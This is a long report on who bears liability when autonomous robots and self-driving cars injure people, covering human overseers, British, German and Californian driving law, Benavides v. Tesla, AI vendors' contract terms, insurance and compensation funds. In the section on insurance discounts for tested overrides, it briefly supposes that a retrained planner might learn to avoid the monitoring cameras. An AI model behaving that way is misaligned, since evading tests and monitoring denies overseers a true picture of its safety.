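This result no longer holds if a court overestimates human attention. Suppose the court assumes that an overseer catches 90% of errors when the true figure is 30%. The hospital would spend $4,000 to avoid a finding of negligence, the developer would spend $3,000, and the total cost would be $10,500, which is more than if nobody had taken any precaution. A court can easily make this error after an accident, because by then everyone knows where the overseer should have been looking.

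In *Artificial Intelligence, Inattention and Liability Rules* (2024), Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana model a manufacturer that decides how many situations its system can handle alone and a user who must deal with the rest. Users are sometimes inattentive, and only some of them know it. Raising the manufacturer's share of liability can lead the manufacturer to invest more in the system, but it can also slow adoption, which is why Abbott objects to strict liability.

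### Rules that tie liability to control

Many proposals start from the idea that liability should follow control. In moral philosophy, the theory of meaningful human control requires that at least one person who designs or operates a system understands what it can do and can take responsibility for it. Baum and colleagues, who build on that theory, hold the person who sets an agent's limits answerable even without fault, because that person could have taken precautions earlier. By the same reasoning, Uber had more control over the Tempe crash than its absence from the car suggests, because it had months to change the braking rules.

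If liability depends on control, a company can benefit from giving up control. For example, a robotics company might stop monitoring the robots it sells to a hospital so that it could say the hospital was in charge. Courts would therefore have to ask what control the company could reasonably have kept.

A narrower rule would protect overseers from blame unless they had the information, time and authority to act. This is fair, but on its own it could leave victims worse off, because a visitor hit by the robot loses the vicarious liability claim against the hospital if the overseer did nothing wrong. The rule should therefore be paired with one that makes the hospital directly liable for relying on an overseer who could not do the job. Htin proposes such a duty, under which a deployer is negligent if it puts a person in charge without designing the work around what people can do.

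Tschider would go further, with a statute to stop people being used as liability shields. Liability would shift from the "humans in the loop" to the "humans outside the loop", meaning the people who choose the data and who design, train and test the system. A robotics company could then no longer answer every claim by blaming its control room operators. The rule would suit the Tempe braking design. It would work less well for an accident caused mainly by the deployer, such as one in which the hospital switched off a working alarm, because the people who built the system had done their job properly.

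Developers would want a defence for cases in which an overseer ignored their system's warning. Without one, they would have less reason to build good warnings, but a generous defence would give them a reason to warn about everything. If a robot sends 200 alerts in a shift and one in 10,000 is serious, an overseer who investigates them all will find a serious one about every 50 shifts, and will probably stop taking them seriously long before then. Warnings can also come too late to use. Uber's car sounded an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before the impact. A sensible defence would cover only warnings that were specific, rare enough to get attention and early enough to use, and would require the developer to prove all three.

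Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, developers have no such defence against the victim. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the third party. So the nurse would not have to wait for compensation while the robotics company and the hospital argued about an alarm.

| Rule | The Tempe crash | The hospital corridor |
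|---|---|---|
| Liability follows control | Mostly Uber, with a smaller share for the safety driver | The robotics company for the planner, and the hospital for routes and staffing |
| No blame without information, time and authority | The safety driver could still be at fault, since she could see the road and take the wheel | The overseer is not at fault, having had no alert and no view of the nurse |
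| No human shields | Uber cannot use the safety driver's inattention to avoid liability | The robotics company cannot use the overseer's inattention to avoid liability |
| Defence for ignored warnings | Fails, because the alert came too late to use | Fails, because the robot gave no warning |

### Protecting overseers who stop a system in good faith

Overseers can be blamed for overriding a system as well as for failing to override it. Htin describes social workers who are accused of ignoring the data if they override predictive software and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

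The robot's overseer has a similar problem. Suppose a needless stop costs the hospital $4 and a collision costs it $40,000. The hospital should want a stop whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 10,000. But if the overseer loses a $50 bonus for a needless stop and $5,000 in pay for a missed collision, the overseer does better by stopping only when the chance is above about one in 100. When the chance is between those two levels, the overseer has a financial reason not to stop the robot, even though they can see the danger and the button works.

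Protecting overseers who stop a robot in good faith would remove the $50 penalty. The protection should cover claims for damages as well as discipline. If a robot stops in a doorway and delays a stretcher, the hospital or the robot's maker should pay for any resulting harm, because they decided how the robot stops. Protection could depend on the British standard of reasonable belief, judged by what the overseer could see at the time. Stops made for another purpose, such as putting pressure on managers in a pay dispute, would not be protected.

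An overseer with this protection will stop the robot more often than necessary. At 20 needless stops for each collision prevented, the figure used earlier for a very good machine, the extra stops cost $80, compared with $40,000 for an injury. The case for protection is much weaker for remote steering, which is riskier than stopping, so ordinary rules on carelessness could still apply to it.

### When the overseer has nothing to lose

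Removing all of an overseer's liability creates a risk that they stop watching. How serious this risk is depends on why people fail to watch. The threat of liability can do little to keep attention from fading over a long shift, but it can influence whether overseers choose to stream a television show, leave the control room or mute an alarm.

Employment law already has a rule that separates these cases. In Germany, an employee who causes a loss at work normally pays nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary carelessness, and most or all of it for gross carelessness. English law can be harsher. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer's insurer recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly reversed into his father, a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. The German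 approach suits overseers better because it leaves them liable for choices such as Vasquez's while the employer pays for ordinary lapses. Legal immunity for users of self-driving cars goes further by excusing them from watching.

An employer that carries the cost of lapses also has a reason to reduce them, and it has better tools than the threat of a lawsuit. Uber put a second employee back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. A hospital could do the same in its control room, though a camera can show only that the overseer is facing the screen.

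## Automated driving as a worked case

Laws in Britain, Germany and California settle, before any accident, who oversees a self-driving car and who is responsible for it. No legislature has written anything as detailed about liability for hospital robots. The driving laws deal with questions that the nurse's lawyer would have to argue in court, such as whether a person who stops watching is careless, and who pays while the companies dispute the cause.

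### How driving companies use world models

Driving companies use world models mostly before a car reaches the customer. Waymo and Baidu test their software with them, and comma trained its driving policy inside one. XPENG and Nio describe systems that also run in the car to forecast traffic. Wayve has built a series of world models called GAIA, which generate driving video that changes with the car's actions. Wayve uses them to train and test its software on scenes that are rare or dangerous on real roads.

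Regulators still require real-world driving. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before it can run driverless cars commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company that wants to change its approved operating conditions can support its case with simulation, but must also drive another 25,000 miles (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*).

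Even 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence of safety. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital robot, it shows with 95% confidence only that the car crashes less than once every 16,700 miles or so. The rest of the evidence comes from the company's safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, and much of that can rest on simulation. To challenge the testing, a claimant would therefore need access to the world model behind it.

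### Britain's four roles

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport minister can authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The safety standard is at least that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act works together with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and between them they give four parties separate jobs:

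| Party | Who it is | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company, such as a carmaker or software developer, that stands behind the car's self-driving | Keeping the car safe and legal |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could drive but is not driving | Taking over when the car demands it, paying tolls, and not using an obviously dangerous car |
| Licensed operator | The company that oversees a car with no user-in-charge | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |
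| Insurer | The company that insures the car | Compensating people whom the car injures while driving itself |

If the car runs a red light while the user-in-charge is reading, the user commits no offence. The regulator can fine the self-driving entity, and the minister can suspend the car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction. It is a crime to run a car with nobody at the controls unless it has an authorised system and a licensed operator. If a car run illegally in this way kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, under the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*.

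The car can end the user's immunity by issuing a transition demand, a signal that the user must take control within a set period. The Act does not fix the number of seconds, but the period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if the user does not respond.

A user who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period ends. The law firm Shoosmiths expects the user to be responsible for accidents as well as offences from then on. But the user stays immune if the offence happened because the car failed to cope safely with the lack of a response. A defendant only has to produce some evidence of such a failure, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

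Compensation follows a different rule. Under the 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker. It can also limit what it pays a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The nurse therefore does not have to pay for a search through sensors, forecasts and cost functions, because the insurer takes that on with its own lawyers and engineers.

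The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force. The government has aimed to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

### The gap in London

Uber and Wayve began offering rides in London on 3 September 2026, in electric Fords with a licensed driver behind the wheel. The city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The safety driver briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*).

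Cars with a safety driver fall outside the British scheme. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, which is the safety driver's job. The scheme therefore does not give the driver immunity or require the insurer to pay regardless of fault.

Suppose the software swerves towards a cyclist one metre away, closing the gap at one metre per second. The car hits the cyclist after one second, before most drivers could react. The driver was not careless, so the cyclist has no claim against the driver or, through vicarious liability, the driver's employer. The cyclist must prove that one of the companies was careless or that the car was defective. If the same car had been authorised and driving itself with nobody watching, its insurer would have had to pay.

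The companies may have bought insurance that pays more readily than the law requires, but a bystander cannot count on that. Parliament could close the gap by extending the insurer's duty to any car whose software was steering at the time. The change would also cover ordinary driver-assistance systems, so it would probably raise premiums for many private drivers.

Waymo told AFP that it intended to carry passengers in London with nobody behind the wheel by the end of 2026, if the government approved. As of September, no company had begun the approval process for driverless cars.

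### Benavides v. Tesla

American juries have had to decide who pays for a crash when a person was supposed to be supervising the car's software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph, passing a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

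McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash, and that no car of that time would have prevented it.

Angulo and Benavides's family did not deny that McGee was careless. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it let drivers use the system on roads it was not made for and did too little to check that they were watching. Tesla could have restricted the system to suitable highways and monitored drivers' eyes with a camera. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and that its marketing encouraged them to trust the system too much. Their case was about override because Tesla relied on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, and they said Autopilot's design made drivers worse at doing so.

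In August 2025 the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share came to $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

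In Florida, a defendant normally pays only its own share of the damages, so Tesla did not owe the other 67%. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer found liable in such a case would owe the victims the full $129 million.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. Minutes after the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the record. The plaintiffs' specialist then recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla found its own copy. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had hidden nothing. According to Hoodline (2026), they also challenged the recovery of the data.

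California requires driverless cars to record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it in unalterable form for three years. The rule would not have applied to this crash even in California, because the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver-assistance systems. Supervised cars therefore fall outside the special rules there, as they do in London.

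In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

The Chamber's argument about standard features is weak, because a whole industry can lag behind what safety requires, and courts do not normally treat common practice as a complete defence. The punitive award is more vulnerable. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, less than the award, while three times the full loss is $387 million, so the outcome may depend on which figure the judges use.

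### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany has allowed cars with no driver in approved areas, provided that a person called the technical supervisor can step in from outside the car. The Road Traffic Act describes what happens when such a car meets a problem, such as a lorry that it can pass only by crossing a solid line:

1. The car stops in a safe state and alerts the supervisor.
2. It proposes a way to continue and sends data about the scene.
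3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger anyone.
4. The car carries it out.

The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but if it would endanger people, the car must reject it and go to a safe state instead. The car must switch off its self-driving function whenever the supervisor or a passenger orders it to.

The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, because the car must signal for help early enough for the supervisor to respond. This arrangement fits what psychologists know about attention, but it does not protect against mistakes the car fails to detect.

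Under German law, the car's keeper, the person or firm that runs it, must compensate victims even if nobody was careless. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is capped at €10 million, twice the limit for ordinary cars. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers the supervisor's liability. A victim can sue a careless supervisor but must prove the carelessness, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault. A supervisor who approved a fatal manoeuvre could also face prosecution.

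### Remote assistants in the United States

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers or brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car advice or a new goal, or tells it to stop. Under the new rules, an assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. Assistants can therefore veto a plan by stopping the car, although a car that halts in its lane may create a new hazard.

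*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that remote workers at the seven companies the office questioned generally advise the car and do not drive it, though Tesla's workers can also take control at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often these workers step in, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them.

The office also asked about delays. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds one way and Zoox 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At 30 mph, a car travels 6.7 metres in half a second. Having too few assistants can also delay a car, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. California's new rules require companies to explain how they choose the number of assistants on duty, but the rules on assistants set no minimum.

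The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The incident cast doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that contradicts its sensor data, but it requests advice when that data is unclear, so it is poorly equipped to judge the answer.

### California's notices to companies

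Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to send the officer's notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

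The rules attach no fine to the notice itself, but the DMV can respond by limiting a company's fleet size, routes or speeds. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. A claimant could still use earlier notices to show that the company knew about a problem, much as the nurse's lawyer could use the hospital's near-miss records.

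### One handover, second by second

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 25 metres per second, or 56 mph, while the person in the driver's seat reads. The car detects that its lane closes ahead and issues a transition demand. The person has ten seconds to respond. Under the UN rules on automated lane keeping, a car must normally wait at least that long before it begins to stop by itself.

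The car covers 250 metres in those ten seconds. If nobody takes over, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops after another 6.25 seconds and 78 metres. It must therefore issue the demand at least 328 metres before the closure. A road worker is standing by the cones, and the car hits the worker at one of the following moments, with either the system or the person driving.

| Moment | Britain | Germany | California |
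|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The person is immune, and the car's insurer pays | The keeper's insurer pays, and the person escapes liability if they used the system as intended | The worker must prove that the company or person was careless, or that the car was defective |
| 5 seconds after the demand, with no response | The same as before | The keeper's insurer pays, and a slow person may already be careless | A jury may blame both the person and the company |
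| 7 seconds after, the person having taken over at 6 | The person answers for careless driving, but not for a crash that the car had made unavoidable | The law presumes that the person was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays | The person is an ordinary driver, and the company may share the blame for a late alert |
| 12 seconds after, with the car braking by itself | The immunity has ended unless the car failed to stop safely, and the insurer probably still pays | The person is probably careless, and the keeper's insurer pays | A jury may blame both, and police can send the company a notice if the car broke a traffic law |

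In Britain and Germany, the road worker can claim from an insurer at every moment, so the exact second matters mainly to the insurer and the person in the seat. In California it matters to the worker too. State law treats whoever sits in the driver's seat as the car's operator, even while the car drives itself, according to LegalFix's *Section 38750* (2019). The law also requires the company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, but the worker must win a judgment or reach a settlement before collecting.

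Britain gives the person in the seat the strongest legal protection, because their immunity lasts for the whole transition period. German law requires the person to take over without undue delay, and a court would have to judge afterwards whether they did. Takeover times vary widely, so a fixed period gives slow drivers more protection.

The three laws differ most when the car does not demand a takeover. Suppose its world model forecasts an open lane and the car drives through the cones. In Britain, the person remains immune, however obvious the danger. In Germany, the person must take over even without a demand when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope, and may be liable for not noticing. In California, a jury would decide whether the person is liable.

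The German rule gives the road worker one more chance of being saved, but it depends on someone whom the law has allowed to look away. The British rule is more realistic about human attention, and it puts pressure on the company, which cannot blame the person in the seat for a hazard its own car missed.

### What carries over to robots

The hospital could copy the British time limit in its contracts and staff rules, so that the overseer would be responsible for a robot only after the robot had signaled for help and a stated number of seconds had passed.

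The German division of powers also suits robots. A robot should always obey an order to stop, but it should check an order to move, since a remote worker may not see a person behind the robot.

A long transition period would help little in a corridor, where a robot may have only about a second to begin braking. But the robot can stop in little more than a metre, whereas the car on the motorway needs 78 metres. Stopping is also usually safer in a corridor than in a motorway lane, so a robot can stop first and then request help.

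The insurance rules are harder to transfer. Britain and Germany could make the car's insurer pay first because every car on the road already needed insurance, and victims could trace the insurer through the number plate. A hospital robot has no number plate, and the hospital's ordinary liability insurance normally pays only when the hospital is legally liable. A legislature that wanted the British rule for robots would first have to require the machines to be insured and registered.

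Slow speed may not be a good reason to exempt robots from strict liability. German law generally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from the keeper's liability without fault, but the 2021 reform removed that exemption for vehicles driving themselves. The rule covers road vehicles, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital robot.

Licensing depends on an authority that can inspect the machine and withdraw its permit. California's DMV can take a company's cars off the road, and police officers see how those cars behave every day. Hospital corridors have no such patrols, so staff would have to report a hospital robot's mistakes to a regulator, and some would hesitate if the reports embarrassed their employer.

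Roads are also easier to describe than hospitals. They have lanes, signs and speed limits, and a company can list the streets where its cars may run. Hospital corridors have few written rules, and their layout changes whenever someone parks a bed. A list of permitted corridors would not have been enough in the nurse's case, so an approval would also have to cover how far the robot can see and how fast it may go when its view is blocked.

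## Contracts, insurance, compensation funds and legal status for AI

The party that a court orders to compensate the nurse may not bear the loss in the end. An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs, can pass the loss to a supplier, and an insurance policy can pass it to an insurer. Many of these promises have a liability cap, a limit on what the promising party has to pay, and who pays often depends on these caps regardless of who made the mistake.

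### One claim through three organisations

Suppose the nurse's wrist heals so badly that the nurse has to stop working, and local law allows a suit against the hospital. The court awards $600,000. The robotics company promised to indemnify the hospital for up to $400,000 if the robot's planning caused an injury. The software firm promised to indemnify the robotics company for up to one year's licence fees, which are $100,000, if a bad forecast caused an injury. The forecast was wrong, so both promises apply.

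The hospital pays the nurse and recovers $400,000 from the robotics company, which recovers $100,000 from the software firm. The firm whose model made the error bears a sixth of the loss. The split changes if one of the three is insolvent, assuming that an insolvent party pays nothing and has no insurance:

| Who is insolvent | Hospital bears | Robotics company bears | Software firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
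| Nobody | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Software firm | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Robotics company | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Hospital | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital and robotics company | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |

If the robotics company fails, the hospital cannot claim under the software firm's indemnity, because the firm made that promise to the robotics company. At best, the robotics company's liquidator collects the $100,000 and shares it among all the creditors. The hospital could protect itself by getting a direct promise from the software firm or by requiring the robotics company to carry insurance.

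If the hospital fails, the nurse can sue the robotics company over a defective robot, or the software firm over a defective component. The nurse never agreed to the caps, so they do not limit those claims, but the nurse would still have to prove the defect. The table also leaves out the right in many legal systems for a party that has paid the victim to claim a contribution from others who were liable.

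The hospital may also lose its indemnity. If the contract requires someone to watch every robot at all times, the robotics company can refuse to pay because the overseer was looking at another robot that was stuck at a lift. The hospital then pays $600,000 instead of $200,000. A hospital with one overseer for ten robots should not agree to such a clause, since its staff cannot comply.

### What AI companies' terms say about agents

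A world-model licence might resemble the standard terms that companies publish for language-model agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that customers who use its agents have this duty: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. OpenAI promises to cover business customers for claims over a model's output only if the claims concern intellectual property, so this would not cover injury claims.

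Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit the company's indemnity to intellectual property claims. They cap its other liability, including for negligence and strict product liability, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid $24,000 in that period could recover no more than $24,000, even if the service's failure cost it $2 million. The cap does not apply to indemnities, including the customer's promise to cover Anthropic when a third party sues over use that broke Anthropic's rules.

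Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers hardware that could injure people and acts on a model's output without human approval, including a mobile robot in a shared space. A qualified person must be able to "observe the equipment's operation and stop it at any time". The machine must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed, whatever the model outputs.

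These requirements are sensible, and the independent speed limit would have protected the nurse better than the overseer could. They also affect who pays for a claim. If a robotics company ran its robots on Anthropic's model without the speed limit, it could have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages awarded against Anthropic. The indemnity would not apply to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

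The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses went further, requiring customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they built, even if they had broken no rule. OpenAI's own liability had a 12-month cap similar to Anthropic's, but with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

Meta changed its commercial terms on 30 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers are now "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with such AI features". They must also indemnify Meta for claims over the AI agents they use to deal with their own customers. If such an agent misstates a refund policy, the business may face the customer's claim and owe Meta a legal defence. The social network X updated its terms that month to make users responsible for features that act autonomously for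 them.

Customers rarely get to negotiate these terms, though publicity can change them. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed one clause the same day a reporter asked about it. Under that clause, businesses gave up certain claims against OpenAI. Dickinson Wright notes that Congress is considering more liability for companies that build and run agents, while the contracts shift liability to customers.

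### Legal limits on these clauses

A company cannot use a contract with the hospital to reduce what it owes the nurse. The EU's Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. It does let a manufacturer agree not to claim compensation back from a small software company. In the example, the robotics company would bear $400,000 instead of $300,000 if the software company qualified and had such an agreement.

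Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other negligent loss only where that is reasonable. But two businesses can agree which of them bears the cost, as long as the victim is compensated. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The Court of Appeal let the company pass the cost to the firm that hired the machine. A robotics company could use the same kind of clause to pass the cost of an accident to a hospital that uses its robot.

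British law implies a duty of reasonable care into contracts for services. Suppliers of AI agents often replace it with a promise to follow good industry practice, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*. That promise covers how the supplier develops the agent but seldom what the agent will do. A robot buyer would do better to ask for a measurable promise, for example that the robot will stop for a dummy in 99 of 100 staged trials.

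California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. Under that law, a contract cannot excuse a party from liability for fraud or wilful injury, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. A cap on damages for ordinary carelessness between two businesses will usually stand. Most planning failures involve carelessness at worst, so the 12-month cap would probably apply to them.

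### How insurers price a planner

An insurer normally sets a premium from past losses, adding something for its costs and for uncertainty. A new robot has few past losses, so the insurer starts with figures from similar machines and adjusts them as evidence arrives. Suppose it assumes one injury per $1/\mu$ trips and gives that assumption the weight of $k$ trips of experience. After $n$ trips with $x$ injuries, its new estimate is

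$$\hat p = \frac{k\mu + x}{k + n}$$

If an insurer starts with an estimate of one injury per 100,000 trips and gives it the weight of 200,000 trips of data, that is equivalent to two injuries. If it then sees one injury in 600,000 trips, the estimate becomes three injuries in 800,000 trips. At $40,000 per injury, the expected cost falls from 40 cents a trip to 15 cents.

Robots in 200 hospitals would make 600,000 trips in about a month, so a company that shares its records could soon earn a lower premium for common injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so their rate takes longer to estimate. Retraining the world model also makes the old records less useful, because they describe a planner that no longer exists. An insurer that ignored those records would go back to charging for 40 cents of expected harm.

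Insurance is also harder to provide when many customers use the same model. Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a 2% chance a year of a $500,000 loss caused by its robots. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year and will almost never pay more than $5 million. If all the robots run the same model and the losses happen together because of one bad update, the average is still $2 million, but there is a 2% chance each year of a $100 million bill. The insurer must hold enough money to cover that bill, so it will charge more or limit how many customers of one developer it covers.

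Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for both bodily injury and property damage. A world model that plans by generating video, like the one in 1X's humanoid, might fall within such an exclusion even though the robot's purpose is not to make videos. The hospital should check whether the robotics company's policy has such an exclusion, because an indemnity from a small company is worth little without insurance behind it.

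Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than an initial assessment predicted. Such policies mainly suit financial losses from software, while a claim for an injury such as a broken wrist would normally fall under ordinary liability insurance.

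### A discount for a tested override

Insurers could lower the premium for a robot that people can stop, but only if they test whether people do stop it. If the hospital's robots have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, as before, an insurer that adds 25% for costs and uncertainty would charge $12,500.

The insurer could stage 40 failures during normal shifts without telling the overseer when. If the overseer stops the robot in 28 of them, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. A cautious insurer would assume a catch rate of 55% and cut the premium by $6,875. An attentive overseer costs the hospital $4,000 a year, so the hospital would save $2,875. If the insurer assumed a catch rate of only 30%, the discount would be $3,750, less than the overseer costs.

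Under this arrangement, a hospital gains nothing by naming an overseer who cannot do the job. The insurer has no reason to penalize needless stops, since it does not pay for late deliveries. The discount is justified only if the test is sound, so the insurer should test slow and sudden hazards separately and give separate credit for each. It should also repeat the test after a software update, in case the new planner has learned to avoid the cameras.

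### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory liability insurance, which drivers already need, would protect the hospital and the nurse if the robotics company became insolvent. In the earlier example, a policy that paid the robotics company's $400,000 indemnity would reduce the hospital's loss from $600,000 to $200,000. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal for strict liability would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance.

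The strongest objection to compulsory insurance is that it gives insurers a veto. If they refuse to cover a new kind of robot because it has no loss history, nobody can legally use it, and it never acquires one. A legislature could start with a low minimum level of coverage, or create a state insurer of last resort. Delivery robots are a reasonable place to start, because they move slowly and cause injuries similar to those already caused by warehouse vehicles. Insurers would find it much harder to price coverage under a general duty to insure "AI".

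### The Price-Anderson model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when no private insurer would cover a large nuclear accident in full. Operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide more than $15 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress must then decide what to do about any remaining losses.

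American nuclear accident insurance covers suppliers as well as operators, so victims do not have to work out whose component failed. In a serious accident, operators give up many legal defences. Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would buy insurance and promise to pay into a pool after a disaster at any one of them, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants.

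The main objection is that the cap in effect subsidizes the most dangerous activity. Suppose a developer has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the pool holds $15 billion. The uncovered $85 billion has an expected cost of $8.5 million a year, which victims or taxpayers bear and the industry can ignore. Collecting from developers would also be harder than collecting from reactor operators, because reactor operators are few and need a licence, while anyone may build on an open world model.

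Hospital robots do not need such a scheme, because insurers can split even the $100 million bill for a bad update.

### No-fault funds

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept audits or disclose information, and the net is a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

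Workers' compensation may already cover the nurse, though it typically pays only medical bills and part of lost wages, not compensation for pain. Haykel's examples include the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and no-fault car insurance in 12 states. A fund for robot injuries would help visitors and patients most, because they have no workers' compensation.

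The levy is difficult to price without loss data, and a voluntary fund can lose its safer members. Suppose two companies make equal numbers of trips, and injuries are expected to cost 10 cents a trip at one and 40 cents at the other. A flat levy of 25 cents overcharges the safer company, so it leaves. The levy must then rise to 40 cents, and the fund insures only the more dangerous robots. Compulsory membership would prevent this.

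The most serious objection is moral hazard, which compulsory membership does not address. A company that pays the same levy however many people its robots injure has less reason to prevent injuries. Haykel describes two existing remedies. Some no-fault car schemes let people with severe injuries sue, and the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The second suits the nurse's case better, because the fund's lawyers, rather than the nurse, would argue with the robotics company about forecasts and cost functions. Charging higher levies to companies with worse injury records would also help.

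Haykel suggests trying a compensation fund in one narrow area before creating a general one. Hospital robots would be a good candidate, since a doctor can verify a fracture and the hospital knows which robot was in the corridor. Mistakes by software agents, such as a bad purchase, are more varied and easier to exaggerate.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Two American bills from 2025 offered AI developers protection from some liability if they met certain conditions. California's SB 813, as amended that May, would let the state's attorney general charter private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers certified by these organisations would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their systems, provided the developers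 publish documentation on matters such as training data and known failures. The professional would be legally responsible for the result.

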